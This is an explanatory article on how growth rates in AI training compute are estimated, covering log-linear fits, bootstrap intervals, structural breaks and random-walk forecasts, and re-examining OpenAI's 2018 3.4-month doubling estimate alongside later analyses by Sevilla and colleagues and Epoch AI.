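# Re-estimating growth trends in AI compute, data and algorithmic efficiency

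## How a growth rate is estimated and what the estimate assumes

Growth trends in artificial intelligence (AI) are the yearly rates of increase in the resources behind AI systems and in the systems' measured abilities. Researchers estimate these rates from lists of published AI models, and forecasters extend them to predict the size and abilities of future systems. Because the lists are short and the field is young, a few new models can change an estimate considerably. Researchers have revised several of the best-known estimates since 2018.

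The forecasts start from three inputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training data is the text, images or other material a model learns from. For language models, researchers usually count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises when better methods let a model reach the same capabilities with less compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks this gain over time. Much of the data on these trends comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models.

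Forecasters multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. If compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Compute has the longest and cleanest record of the inputs, and it matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (May 2024) attributes about two-thirds of the past decade's performance gains in language models to larger scale.

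Small differences in a growth rate lead to large differences in compute over time because growth compounds. Compute rises about 1,000-fold in five years at 4x a year, and about 3,100-fold at 5x. The same Epoch AI analysis tested both rates by projecting forward from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and released in May 2020. Growth of 4x a year would put the largest model of March 2023 at about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth of 5x would put it at about 2.7 × 10²⁵. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both projections were close to that estimate, but after less than three years they already differed by almost a factor of two.

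### Fitting a line to logarithms

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage makes a straight line when its logarithm is plotted against time. The standard method is therefore to take the base-10 logarithm of each model's compute C, set it against the release date t in years, and find the straight line with the smallest sum of squared distances to the points:

log10(C) = a + b·t

The slope b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year. Compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year, and its doubling time is 12·log10(2)/b months.

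Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard reports growth of 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models, defined here as the five largest by compute. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so b is 0.7 OOM a year and the doubling time is 12 × 0.301/0.7, or 5.2 months. Both results match the dashboard's own figures. The dashboard's 90% interval for the growth rate is 4x to 6x a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months.

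Most such intervals come from a procedure called the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample from the list of models, at random and with replacement, so that some models appear more than once and others drop out, then fits the line again and records the slope. After a thousand or so repetitions, the range that holds the middle 90% of the slopes is the 90% interval. It measures how much the estimate depends on which models happen to be in the list, not the chance that growth will change next year. The simple form of the bootstrap also treats the models as independent of one another, which they may not be.

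How precise the slope is depends mostly on the length of the estimation window, the span of past data that goes into the fit. For n points one year apart, with independent scatter of variance s² around the line, the variance of the slope is

Var(b) = 12·s² / (n·(n² − 1))

For all but the smallest n, this is close to 12·s²/n³. The exact denominator is 990 for ten points and 120 for five, so cutting the window from ten years to five multiplies the variance by 8.25 and the standard error by almost three. Some of that increase comes from having fewer points, but more of it comes from losing the ends of the window, because points near the middle have little effect on the estimated slope.

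Epoch AI estimated that compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. When it used only models since February 2022, its estimate was similar, at 4.4x, but the interval widened to between 1.5x and 11.8x. Compute doubles in about 20 months at the low end of that range and in about three and a half months at the high end. The range is too wide to tell from those two years alone whether growth had changed.

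### Windows, breaks and a six-point example

A long window gives a precise slope only if the growth rate stayed constant throughout. Statisticians call a change in the trend a structural break, which can take two forms. In a level break, the trend line jumps up or down and then continues at its old slope, as when a one-off investment makes every later model ten times larger than it would have been. In a slope break, the growth rate itself changes.

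A one-time jump and a change in growth rate are easy to confuse in a fit that allows for neither. For example, if ten yearly points have a true growth rate of 5x a year and a single tenfold jump halfway, a straight line fitted to all ten has a slope of 0.85 OOM a year, or 7.1x, although compute never grew at that rate during the period.

Forecasters usually choose the data in one of three ways. With an expanding window, they keep every point and add new ones as they arrive. With a rolling window, they keep only the latest stretch, say five years, and drop the oldest point whenever they add a new one. With a discounted window, they keep every point but give older ones less weight, for instance by halving the weight with each year of age. All three are weighted least-squares fits that differ only in how the weight on a point depends on its age.

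Suppose the largest models of six successive years have log10 compute of 23.0, 23.7, 24.4, 25.1, 25.5 and 25.9. Growth is 0.7 OOM a year for three years and 0.4 OOM for the next two. The forecast for three years after the last point depends heavily on the weights:

| Data in the fit | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six points, equal weight | 3.9x | 6.1 months | 58-fold |
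| All six points, weight halved with each year of age | 3.2x | 7.1 months | 34-fold |
| Last three points | 2.5x | 9.0 months | 16-fold |

The forecasts differ by a factor of almost four even though nobody disputes the data. Even the standard 90% interval for the six-point slope, 3.2x to 4.7x a year, excludes 2.5x, because the formula assumes that the slope stayed constant throughout the period.

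Which row is right depends on what happened in the fourth year. If developers ran into a lasting limit, the last three points give the better estimate. If two large projects were merely delayed, the six-point line does. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, a 2024 paper on economic forecasting, concludes that there is no known fully satisfactory procedure for choosing which data points to include or how to weight them.

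In the paper, the best weights depend on how the trend changes. If it shifts often and by small amounts, they are close to a steady discount with age. If it shifts rarely and by a lot, they are constant within each regime and rise or fall at the break. The older regime can still get some weight, because data from before a break can improve a forecast, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*.

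Letting the data choose the window helps somewhat. In the simulations in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), a rolling window selected this way gave forecasts about as accurate as the full sample's when nothing changed. After a break or a gradual shift, its error relative to the full sample's was lower by at least 0.28. However, these results come only from simulated series. A selection rule also needs enough past forecasts to compare, and six yearly records are too few to provide them.

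### Deciding whether a line has bent

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. Analysts therefore charge for the extra parameters, commonly with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For normally distributed scatter it is

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

Here n is the number of points, k the number of parameters and RSS the sum of squared distances from the fitted line. The model with the lower value of the criterion is selected. A slope break adds two parameters, the new slope and the date of the break. To be selected, a bent line must therefore cut RSS by about 9% with 100 points, or about 26% with 20 points.

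The criterion is less reliable when the date of the break is unknown. An analyst who tries every possible date and keeps the best will sometimes find a bend in pure noise, especially near the end of the series, where two or three unusual AI models can make up a whole segment. Epoch AI guarded against this in 2024 by rejecting any break date that left fewer than ten points on one side, and by repeating the comparison in 1,000 bootstrap samples to see how often it selected the same statistical model. The ten-point rule would prevent an analyst from finding any break in the six-point series, however obvious it looked. It also delays the detection of a real change until enough AI models have accumulated after it.

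A break in a model's parameters does not necessarily change how well it forecasts, and forecasts can get better or worse without a break. Rossi (2021) makes this point in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, a survey of the economic literature, and recommends evaluating the forecasts themselves. One way is the expanding-window test, which fits a curve to the data up to some date, scores its predictions of later data, then moves the date forward and repeats. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) similarly compares candidate curves by how well each predicts data outside the fit.

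### A fixed trend or a random walk

The straight-line fit assumes that the trend is fixed and that each year's value is scattered independently around it. This assumption matters more for the forecast than for the slope. Under it, even after a year of unusually low compute, the next year's value is expected to be back on the line.

The main alternative is a random walk with drift, in which each year's value equals the previous year's value plus an average step b and a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so if a delay lowers the series by half an order of magnitude, the series continues from that lower level with no tendency to return to its earlier path.

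If the forecaster knows the slope exactly, the variance of the forecast error is s² at every horizon under the fixed trend, but T·s² at a horizon of T years under the random walk. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, a university lecture note, adds that most economists regard the fixed trend's constant-width interval as too optimistic, because in their experience outcomes fall outside it far more often than they should.

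In practice the forecaster must also estimate the drift, from m observed yearly changes. The average of m changes has variance s²/m. Carrying it forward T years multiplies the error by T and the variance by T², and the two sources of error are independent, so the total is

s²·(T + T²/m)

With five observed changes, the variance is 1.2·s² one year ahead, 10·s² five years ahead and 100·s² twenty years ahead. Future shocks account for most of the variance until T = m, after which uncertainty about the drift accounts for most of it. This is a reason for caution about any forecast whose horizon is longer than the period its data cover.

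Under the random walk, the drift estimate is the last value minus the first, divided by m, because everything between them cancels. The estimate therefore depends only on the two ends of the window, and an unusual model at either end shifts it directly. Its variance is inversely proportional to m, so halving the window doubles the variance. Under the fixed trend, halving the window would multiply the variance by about eight. An analyst who fits a straight line to data that follow a random walk will therefore greatly overestimate the precision of the slope.

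In the six-point example, the drift is 0.58 OOM a year, close to the fitted slope, and the projection is 55-fold growth in the three years after the last point. With only five changes from which to estimate the size of the shocks, the 95% interval runs from about 5-fold to 550-fold, and the 16-fold forecast is well within it. The fixed trend gives a higher central forecast of 87-fold growth from the last point, with an interval from 16-fold to about 470-fold. It is higher because the fitted line passes above the last point, and a forecaster who believes in the line expects a return to it.

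### Testing the random walk on past technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested the random walk on historical data. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs fell at a statistically significant rate. For each possible past date, they estimated the drift from the latest five yearly changes and forecast all the later years in the series. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for twenty years ahead or less. They pooled the forecasts because most of the series had only ten to forty observations, too few to show much individually.

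The mean squared errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to T + T²/m, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, with a coefficient of 0.63, and the distribution of errors then matched the model's. This coefficient is somewhat ad hoc, since estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, a value inconsistent with the forecast errors. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

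Their evidence favours a long estimation window. Forecast errors kept falling as they extended the window from four yearly changes to sixteen, roughly as they should if the underlying rates were stable. Some series contain clear breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make the forecasts unreliable overall. Forecasts more than eleven years ahead showed signs of bias, with costs falling somewhat more slowly than predicted.

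A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared this method with Wright's law, in which costs fall with cumulative production instead of time. Their forecasts were mostly wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, so using production data did not remove the large errors.

These results may make trend extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using each full series, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen, and their selection excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. The fastest in their set, DNA sequencing, improved by a factor of about 2.3 a year, less than half the 5x rate of frontier training compute.

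Farmer and Lafond's data are unit costs, whereas training compute is a quantity that developers decide to buy. In an appendix on solar capacity, they remark that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. For training compute, their formula is therefore better read as a guide to how errors grow with the forecast horizon than as a tested estimate of their size.

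## OpenAI's 2018 compute doubling time and the data that followed

One of the best-known estimates of growth in training compute comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018). Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year. Extending that rate from the largest model of 2017 to March 2023 would have overestimated GPT-4's training compute about 4,000-fold.

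### What OpenAI measured

Amodei and Hernandez fitted a line to 15 AI systems from 2012 to the end of 2017. They chose systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were documented well enough to estimate that compute. The list runs from image-recognition networks such as AlexNet (September 2012), through speech recognition and translation systems, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves.

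OpenAI counted the operations directly when a paper described its network fully. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the chips' speed, which it usually assumed was a third of their rated speed. It aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three. The two methods agreed within 10% for AlexNet.

Errors of that size hardly affect the estimated doubling time. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold in 61 months, from about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet to about 1.6 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Those two systems alone imply a doubling time of 3.3 months. If the figure for AlphaGo Zero were three times too high or too low, the doubling time would be 3.7 or 3.1 months. However, even small differences in doubling time matter over five and a half years. The post originally gave 3.5 months, as quoted by AI Impacts, and using that figure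 instead of 3.4 changes the projection by almost 50%.

OpenAI attributed part of the growth to faster chips, but most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Most results up to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors, and large projects in the next two years used 10 to 100. In 2016 and 2017, new training methods and specialised chips raised the limit again. Growth of this kind comes in steps, and the next step may not come in time to sustain the trend.

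Amodei and Hernandez saw room for several more years of growth, because the largest training runs used hardware costing only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. They thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue" in the short term, but added that they could not tell from past trends how long it would last. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, went further and told a congressional hearing that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years.

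In November 2019 OpenAI added older systems to its analysis and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. The most recent system in the new chart was AlphaZero, released almost two years earlier.

### Reasons to expect less from fast growth

The first objections concerned cost. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Compute was growing much faster than its price was falling, so he projected that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in about four years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US economic output, in five to six. Carey allowed another three to four years in case specialised chips made compute 1,000 times cheaper. He concluded that the trend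 could last at most 3.5 to 10 years and stressed that it could end sooner.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel argued that the data could just as easily support later dates for advanced AI, though many readers had taken the fast growth in compute as a sign that very capable systems were closer than they had thought. The amount of progress from 2012 to 2017 was already known. If that progress took far more compute than people had assumed, then each unit of compute had produced less progress than they had thought.

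Someone who assumed that compute had followed Moore's law, doubling every two years, would have expected it to rise about sevenfold, or 0.85 orders of magnitude. It actually rose by about 5.5 orders of magnitude. Since the total progress was the same, each tenfold increase in compute produced between a seventh and a sixth of the progress this person had believed.

Garfinkel also argued that faster growth in spending reaches its limits sooner. If compute was the main driver of progress, he reasoned, a slowdown was likely soon, and AI would be less advanced by then than people hoped. He noted that in other fields, such as drug development, observers nearly always treat fast-growing inputs as bad news for future research.

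The main counterargument is that if a system needs roughly the computing power of a human brain to match human abilities, faster growth in compute brings that match sooner, regardless of the returns to compute before then. Garfinkel acknowledged this argument but thought it would be hard to estimate the threshold convincingly, to show that compute will reach it before growth stops, and to show that compute is nearly all that is missing. *On AI and Compute*, a reply to him and Carey, accepted that people should probably lower their estimate of algorithms by default, but also raised the possibility that compute would pass the brain's level before the trend ended.

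Garfinkel was right that the growth rate could not last, but his expectation that progress would then disappoint was less accurate. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, during the slowdown, and could write passable code even though OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to.

### Later models and the 2018 line

Alex Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (April 2021) added newer models to OpenAI's chart. He found that the compute used in the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling around ten times in the previous three years. He calculated that AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and that GPT-3 used about 1.5 times as much. A model on the trend line would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

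Lohn and Musser (2022) came to the opposite conclusion about GPT-3. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued largely uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3. They compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's fitted line, not with the previous record. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, while the line was at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ on its release date. GPT-3 was therefore below the line by a factor of 5.5, or only eight months of growth at a 3.4-month doubling time. A gap of that size is easy to miss on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude.

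The gap grew. By the end of 2021 the line had passed 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 250 times GPT-3's compute. Lohn and Musser calculated that training a model with that much compute would cost over $450 million at Google's cloud prices, and that by June 2026 a model on the line would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. Even if the price of compute halved every two years, the cost would pass that level only 11 months later. They concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years, if it had not already.

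### One trend or two

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, re-estimated the trend using 123 models published between 1952 and 2022. They selected models mainly for their citations, historical importance or record results, but chose those from 2020 onwards more subjectively because there had been little time for them to be cited. To allow for errors in the compute estimates, they multiplied each one by a random number between ½ and 2 in every bootstrap sample.

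"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" found three trends in training compute. It doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to Moore's law, and about every 6 months from 2010 to 2022. A separate group of models, which used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the rest, appeared in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's first AlphaGo. Compute within this group doubled about every 10 months, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months.

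To see why their result differed from OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues divided their data at AlphaZero's release in December 2017. The doubling times below are in months, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Models | Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) | 5.7 (5.0–6.8) |
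| Large-scale, from Sept 2015 | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) | 10.7 (7.8–27.2) |

A re-estimate using 31 models instead of 15 found almost the same doubling time as OpenAI for the same years, so the 3.4-month figure was a reasonable description of that period.

Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations for what came next. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or the large-scale models may have formed a separate trend from late 2015. In the second case, OpenAI got a steep slope because it fitted one line through two groups. They preferred the second explanation, partly because the growth of regular-scale models barely changed after 2017, and partly because a few companies had started to spend far more than anyone before them.

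The evidence for two trends is weaker than it appears. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a numerical threshold that reproduced their selection. They found similar doubling times with other thresholds but said they were not confident in the distinction. Separating the groups also does not remove the slowdown, because the doubling time of the large-scale models rose from 3.0 to 8.7 months.

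In every row of the table, growth over the whole period is slower than in either part, which can happen only if the fitted line drops where the two periods meet. For all models together, the earlier line ends near 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017 and the later one starts near 5 × 10¹⁹, about 20 times lower. The drop may partly reflect the many more ordinary models in the later sample, but it also suggests that compute was unusually high in the last months of OpenAI's window.

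### Extrapolating to GPT-4

GPT-4 came out 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled about 19 times in that period, growing roughly half a million-fold. AlphaGo Zero used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the largest model of March 2023 would have needed about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At the prices Lohn and Musser used, training it would have cost more than $400 billion, twice what Carey thought even the US government could spend.

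Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It labels this estimate low-precision because it had to infer the figure from the hardware and the length of training, but no plausible error could explain the roughly 4,000-fold gap between the estimate and the extrapolation. xAI's 2025 model Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about half a percent of what the extrapolation gives for two years earlier.

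Much of the error comes from starting the forecast at AlphaGo Zero, which used a record amount of compute. Working back from Lohn and Musser's figure for the day of GPT-3's release puts OpenAI's trend line at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in October 2017, and AlphaGo Zero used about 50 times that. A forecast that starts from the line gives 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for March 2023, which is about 80 times too high instead of 4,000. The slope accounts for the remaining factor of 80.

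AlphaGo Zero was an unusual model to start from. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found that it and AlphaGo Master, another Go program from the same year, used over ten times more compute than any earlier model. Nobody published another model at a similar scale until 2020. Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trends to record-setting models for this reason, since a few expensive projects can dominate the result. Measuring growth from one prominent model to another shows how much the choice matters:

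| From | To | Months | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero | 61 | 320,000x | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 | 31 | 2x | 32 months |
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 34 | 64x | 5.7 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | GPT-4 | 65 | 124x | 9.3 months |
| AlexNet | GPT-4 | 126 | 40 million x | 5.0 months |

Compute growth looks very fast before AlphaGo Zero and almost flat after it. Over the full ten and a half years, compute doubled every 5.0 months, close to the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for all models.

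The short window made the slope uncertain but does not explain why the forecast was too high. OpenAI's post gave no interval for the doubling time, but the later 31-model fit to the same years gives 2.8 to 6.2 months. Extrapolating from the level of OpenAI's line in October 2017, that interval implies between 4 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4 falls inside this range, but a range of almost four orders of magnitude is of little use for planning. The forecast also covered a slightly longer period than the data. In the random-walk formula, that is the point at which uncertainty about the growth rate starts to contribute more to forecast error than future shocks do.

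A one-time rise in budgets better explains why OpenAI's trend overestimated later growth. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. If these are approximately right, spending on the most prominent models jumped and then fell, while OpenAI's trend could continue only if spending kept rising several-fold every year. The global chip shortage and the difficulty of building large computing clusters may have slowed growth further. Epoch AI later suggested, without much confidence, that before 2018 developers were catching up with compute that was already available.

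The later data allow a rough estimate of how large the jump was and how much of it lasted. If compute had doubled every 5.7 months from AlexNet onwards, it would have grown about 1,700-fold by October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used roughly 190 times as much compute as that trend implies, which is consistent with the large-scale models using two to three orders of magnitude more than the others. GPT-4 was only about nine times above the same trend in 2023. Measured in orders of magnitude, a little over half of AlphaGo Zero's lead was temporary, and the rest looks like a lasting rise in spending. Nobody could have separated the two in 2018, because the 5.7-month rate comes from data that run to 2022.

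## Epoch AI's 2024 re-estimate of training compute growth

In May 2024, Epoch AI re-estimated the growth of training compute using 333 models released since 2010. Sevilla and colleagues had used 98 models, also starting from 2010, in their 2022 paper. Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of the recent trend and a baseline for forecasts. The estimates behind this recommendation ranged from 3.3x to almost 10x a year, depending on which models it counted and what kind of curve it fitted.

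### What re-estimation on new data can detect

The largest group in the analysis is notable models, which Epoch AI selects by citations, record results, historical importance or wide use, much as Sevilla and colleagues did. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for these models has grown 4.1x a year since 2010, close to the 4.4x in the 2022 analysis.

Other estimates from the same database are just as close. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a doubling time of 5.6 months for 2010 to March 2023, or 4.4x a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also gave 4.4x a year in September 2025.

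This stability is weak evidence about recent growth, because each estimate shares most of its data with the one before. Suppose growth had fallen to 2x a year in February 2022. If models had appeared at an even rate since 2010, a straight line fitted to all of them would have reflected only about 7% of the change in slope by May 2024. The estimate would have fallen from 4.1x to 3.9x, which is inside its 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Models have probably appeared more often in recent years, which would raise the 7% somewhat.

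An analyst can avoid this by fitting only the new models, but then there is too little data. For models since February 2022, Epoch AI estimates growth of 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, nine times the standard error for the full period. A test at the 90% level would therefore have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 4.1x only if growth had risen to almost 20x a year or compute had begun to shrink.

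If notable models keep appearing at the same rate, the variance of the estimated slope falls with the cube of the window's length. Just under four years of new data would be enough to detect a fall in annual growth from 4.1x to 2x with the same reliability, but telling 4x from 5x would take about eight years. Refitting the trend every few months could therefore reveal a drastic fall or rise in compute growth, but not the moderate changes that most forecasts depend on.

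### From a relative threshold to a running top ten

Notable models scatter widely around their trend because they include cheap academic projects as well as the most expensive ones. Forecasters usually care more about the largest models, and Epoch AI changed how it selects them. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues counted a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its training compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time. In 2024, Epoch AI defined a frontier model as one among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

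Applied to the 2024 data, the old rule gives growth of 3.7x a year since 2010 (90% interval 3.4x to 4.0x). The new definition, the running top ten, gives 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x). The intervals do not overlap, even though both estimates describe the largest models in the same database over the same years. Forecasts based on the two rates differ about sixfold after five years.

Under the old rule, when researchers publish many small models in a year, the average falls and a medium-sized model can pass the threshold for large models. Epoch AI gave this as a reason for switching to a top ten, which small models do not affect. It added that the new definition is less sensitive to outliers and closer to what people mean by the frontier.

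Outliers can also distort a sample by raising the compute threshold for later models. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a Georgetown University analysis of Epoch AI's data, kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. Under that rule, AlphaGo Zero's record excludes every later model that used less than a tenth of its compute, even if that model was typical of its time. A running top ten is less affected because AlphaGo Zero takes up only one place.

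Epoch AI tested whether its growth rate for frontier models depended on using a top-ten list. For every list length from 5 to 20, the rate was between 5.15x and 5.44x. This is reassuring, but the lists overlap heavily, since every model in the top five is also in the top ten. Every list also becomes more selective as developers publish more models. A top-ten list includes a third of the models in a field of 30 but only a thirtieth in a field of 300. This increasing selectivity, rather than faster growth in the compute used for the largest training runs, may explain some of the gap between 5.3x for frontier models and 4.1x for notable models.

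The documentation for Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) now uses the running top ten as its standard definition of a frontier model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) used the same rule to estimate that training costs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016.

### Four curves and a break in 2018

Epoch AI compared four descriptions of the trend: a simple exponential, a kinked exponential where only the slope changes at a break, a discontinuous exponential where the level can also jump, and hyperbolic growth. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

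For notable models, the simple exponential had the best (lowest) BIC score, 1,351.9. The hyperbolic curve scored 2.7 points worse, the kinked one 6.2 and the discontinuous one 9.5. The simple exponential's lead was uncertain, because each alternative beat it in 24% to 46% of bootstrap samples. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

The kinked fit to notable models also shows that estimating the break date from the data can make the later growth rate very uncertain. The estimated growth after the break was 5.6x a year, with a 90% interval from 3.9x to more than 100,000x. The interval for the break date extended to October 2023, only seven months before the data ended, and a slope measured over so short a time can take almost any value when converted to a yearly rate. Epoch AI's ten-model minimum does not prevent this, because ten notable models can appear within a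 few months.

The results for frontier models were much clearer. Epoch AI fitted all four curves with and without two large outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The brackets hold 90% intervals:

| Models | Curve | BIC | Latest growth per year | Break date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both AlphaGo models | Simple | 239.3 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | none |
| | Kinked | 201.4 | 3.3x (2.8–4.1) | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016–Jan 2018) |
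| | Discontinuous | 195.1 | 4.4x (3.7–5.3) | June 2018 (Dec 2016–Apr 2019) |
| | Hyperbolic | 276.1 | rising | none |
| Without them | Simple | 222.4 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | none |
| | Kinked | 201.5 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016–Aug 2019) |
| | Discontinuous | 203.2 | 4.8x (3.8–6.0) | Aug 2018 (Sept 2014–June 2020) |
| | Hyperbolic | 261.6 | rising | none |

Scores are comparable only within the same set of models. In both sets, the kinked and discontinuous curves scored better than the simple one in every bootstrap sample, and the hyperbolic curve scored worst. Lohn found much the same in 2023 with his own selection rule, under which a kinked line scored 32 points better than a straight one.

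Cross-validation gives less support for a break. Epoch AI repeatedly fitted each curve to nine-tenths of the models and measured its error on the rest. Without the AlphaGo models, the mean squared error was 0.53 for the simple curve, 0.51 for the kinked one and 0.54 for the discontinuous one. Adding the kink hardly improved predictions, though it greatly improved the BIC score. The test is also weak evidence about forecasting, because for most held-out models the fitted data included newer ones.

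This conflict was sharper for Google DeepMind's top models. A discontinuous fit had a BIC score 34 points better than a simple exponential, but its cross-validation error was higher, at 1.50 compared with 1.37, and Epoch AI kept the simple exponential. By that standard, the discontinuous fit for frontier models excluding AlphaGo would also fail, and the kinked fit would only just pass.

Epoch AI preferred to summarize frontier growth as 4.2x a year after 2018, but said it was not confident in this interpretation. It attributed the slowdown to training runs above about 10²² FLOP needing large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build. That slowdown could have been gradual, but none of the four curves represents a gradual slowdown, so the kink in 2018 may only be the closest available approximation.

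### Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

Epoch AI excluded the AlphaGo models from its preferred estimate for two reasons. It called them "non-central examples of modern machine learning" because they were game-playing systems trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and spent most of their compute simulating games to generate data. It also said these two models alone distort the frontier trend, making growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

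In the kinked fit, including the two outlier models lowers growth after the break from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. Over five years, this reduces total growth from about 1,300-fold to about 390-fold. Both models came out just before the estimated break and are far above the trend. Because the two parts of the line must connect, the line bends near these high points, so its later part starts too high and must rise more slowly to meet the models of 2024.

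The discontinuous curve can instead drop after AlphaGo Zero. It gives 4.4x with the two AlphaGo models and 4.8x without them, a much smaller difference. Epoch AI describes the kinked curve as the best fit when the AlphaGo models are included, but in its table the discontinuous curve scores 6.3 points better. By Epoch AI's own criterion, the estimate with AlphaGo should be 4.4x rather than 3.3x, and excluding the two models matters less than the lower figure suggests.

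Excluding the two models hardly changes the simple exponential fit, because they date from 2017, near the middle of the 2010 to 2024 window, whereas AlphaGo Zero was at the end of the window in OpenAI's 2018 analysis. Including them makes the break date look more certain than it is, narrowing its interval from almost three years to 13 months.

Excluding the two models has to be justified by what kind of models they were, not by the effect on the result or a better fit afterwards. When Sevilla and colleagues removed the same two from their list of record-setters for 2016 to 2022, the share of variance that the trend explained rose from 66% to 93%, but removing the points furthest from a line nearly always improves the fit.

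The argument for excluding AlphaGo Zero because it used reinforcement learning has become much weaker since 2024, as developers now use this method for a large share of language model training. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, just as AlphaGo Zero's went into playing games. Excluding AlphaGo Zero on this ground would therefore require excluding many of today's leading models too, or subtracting part of their compute.

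A better argument is that the AlphaGo models had little influence on later budgets, as the gap until 2020 suggests. Rahman and colleagues found no later game-playing model above 10²³ FLOP. Lyzhov's estimate puts AlphaStar above that level, but AlphaStar came from the same developer as the AlphaGo models, so it does not show that other developers had begun to train at this scale.

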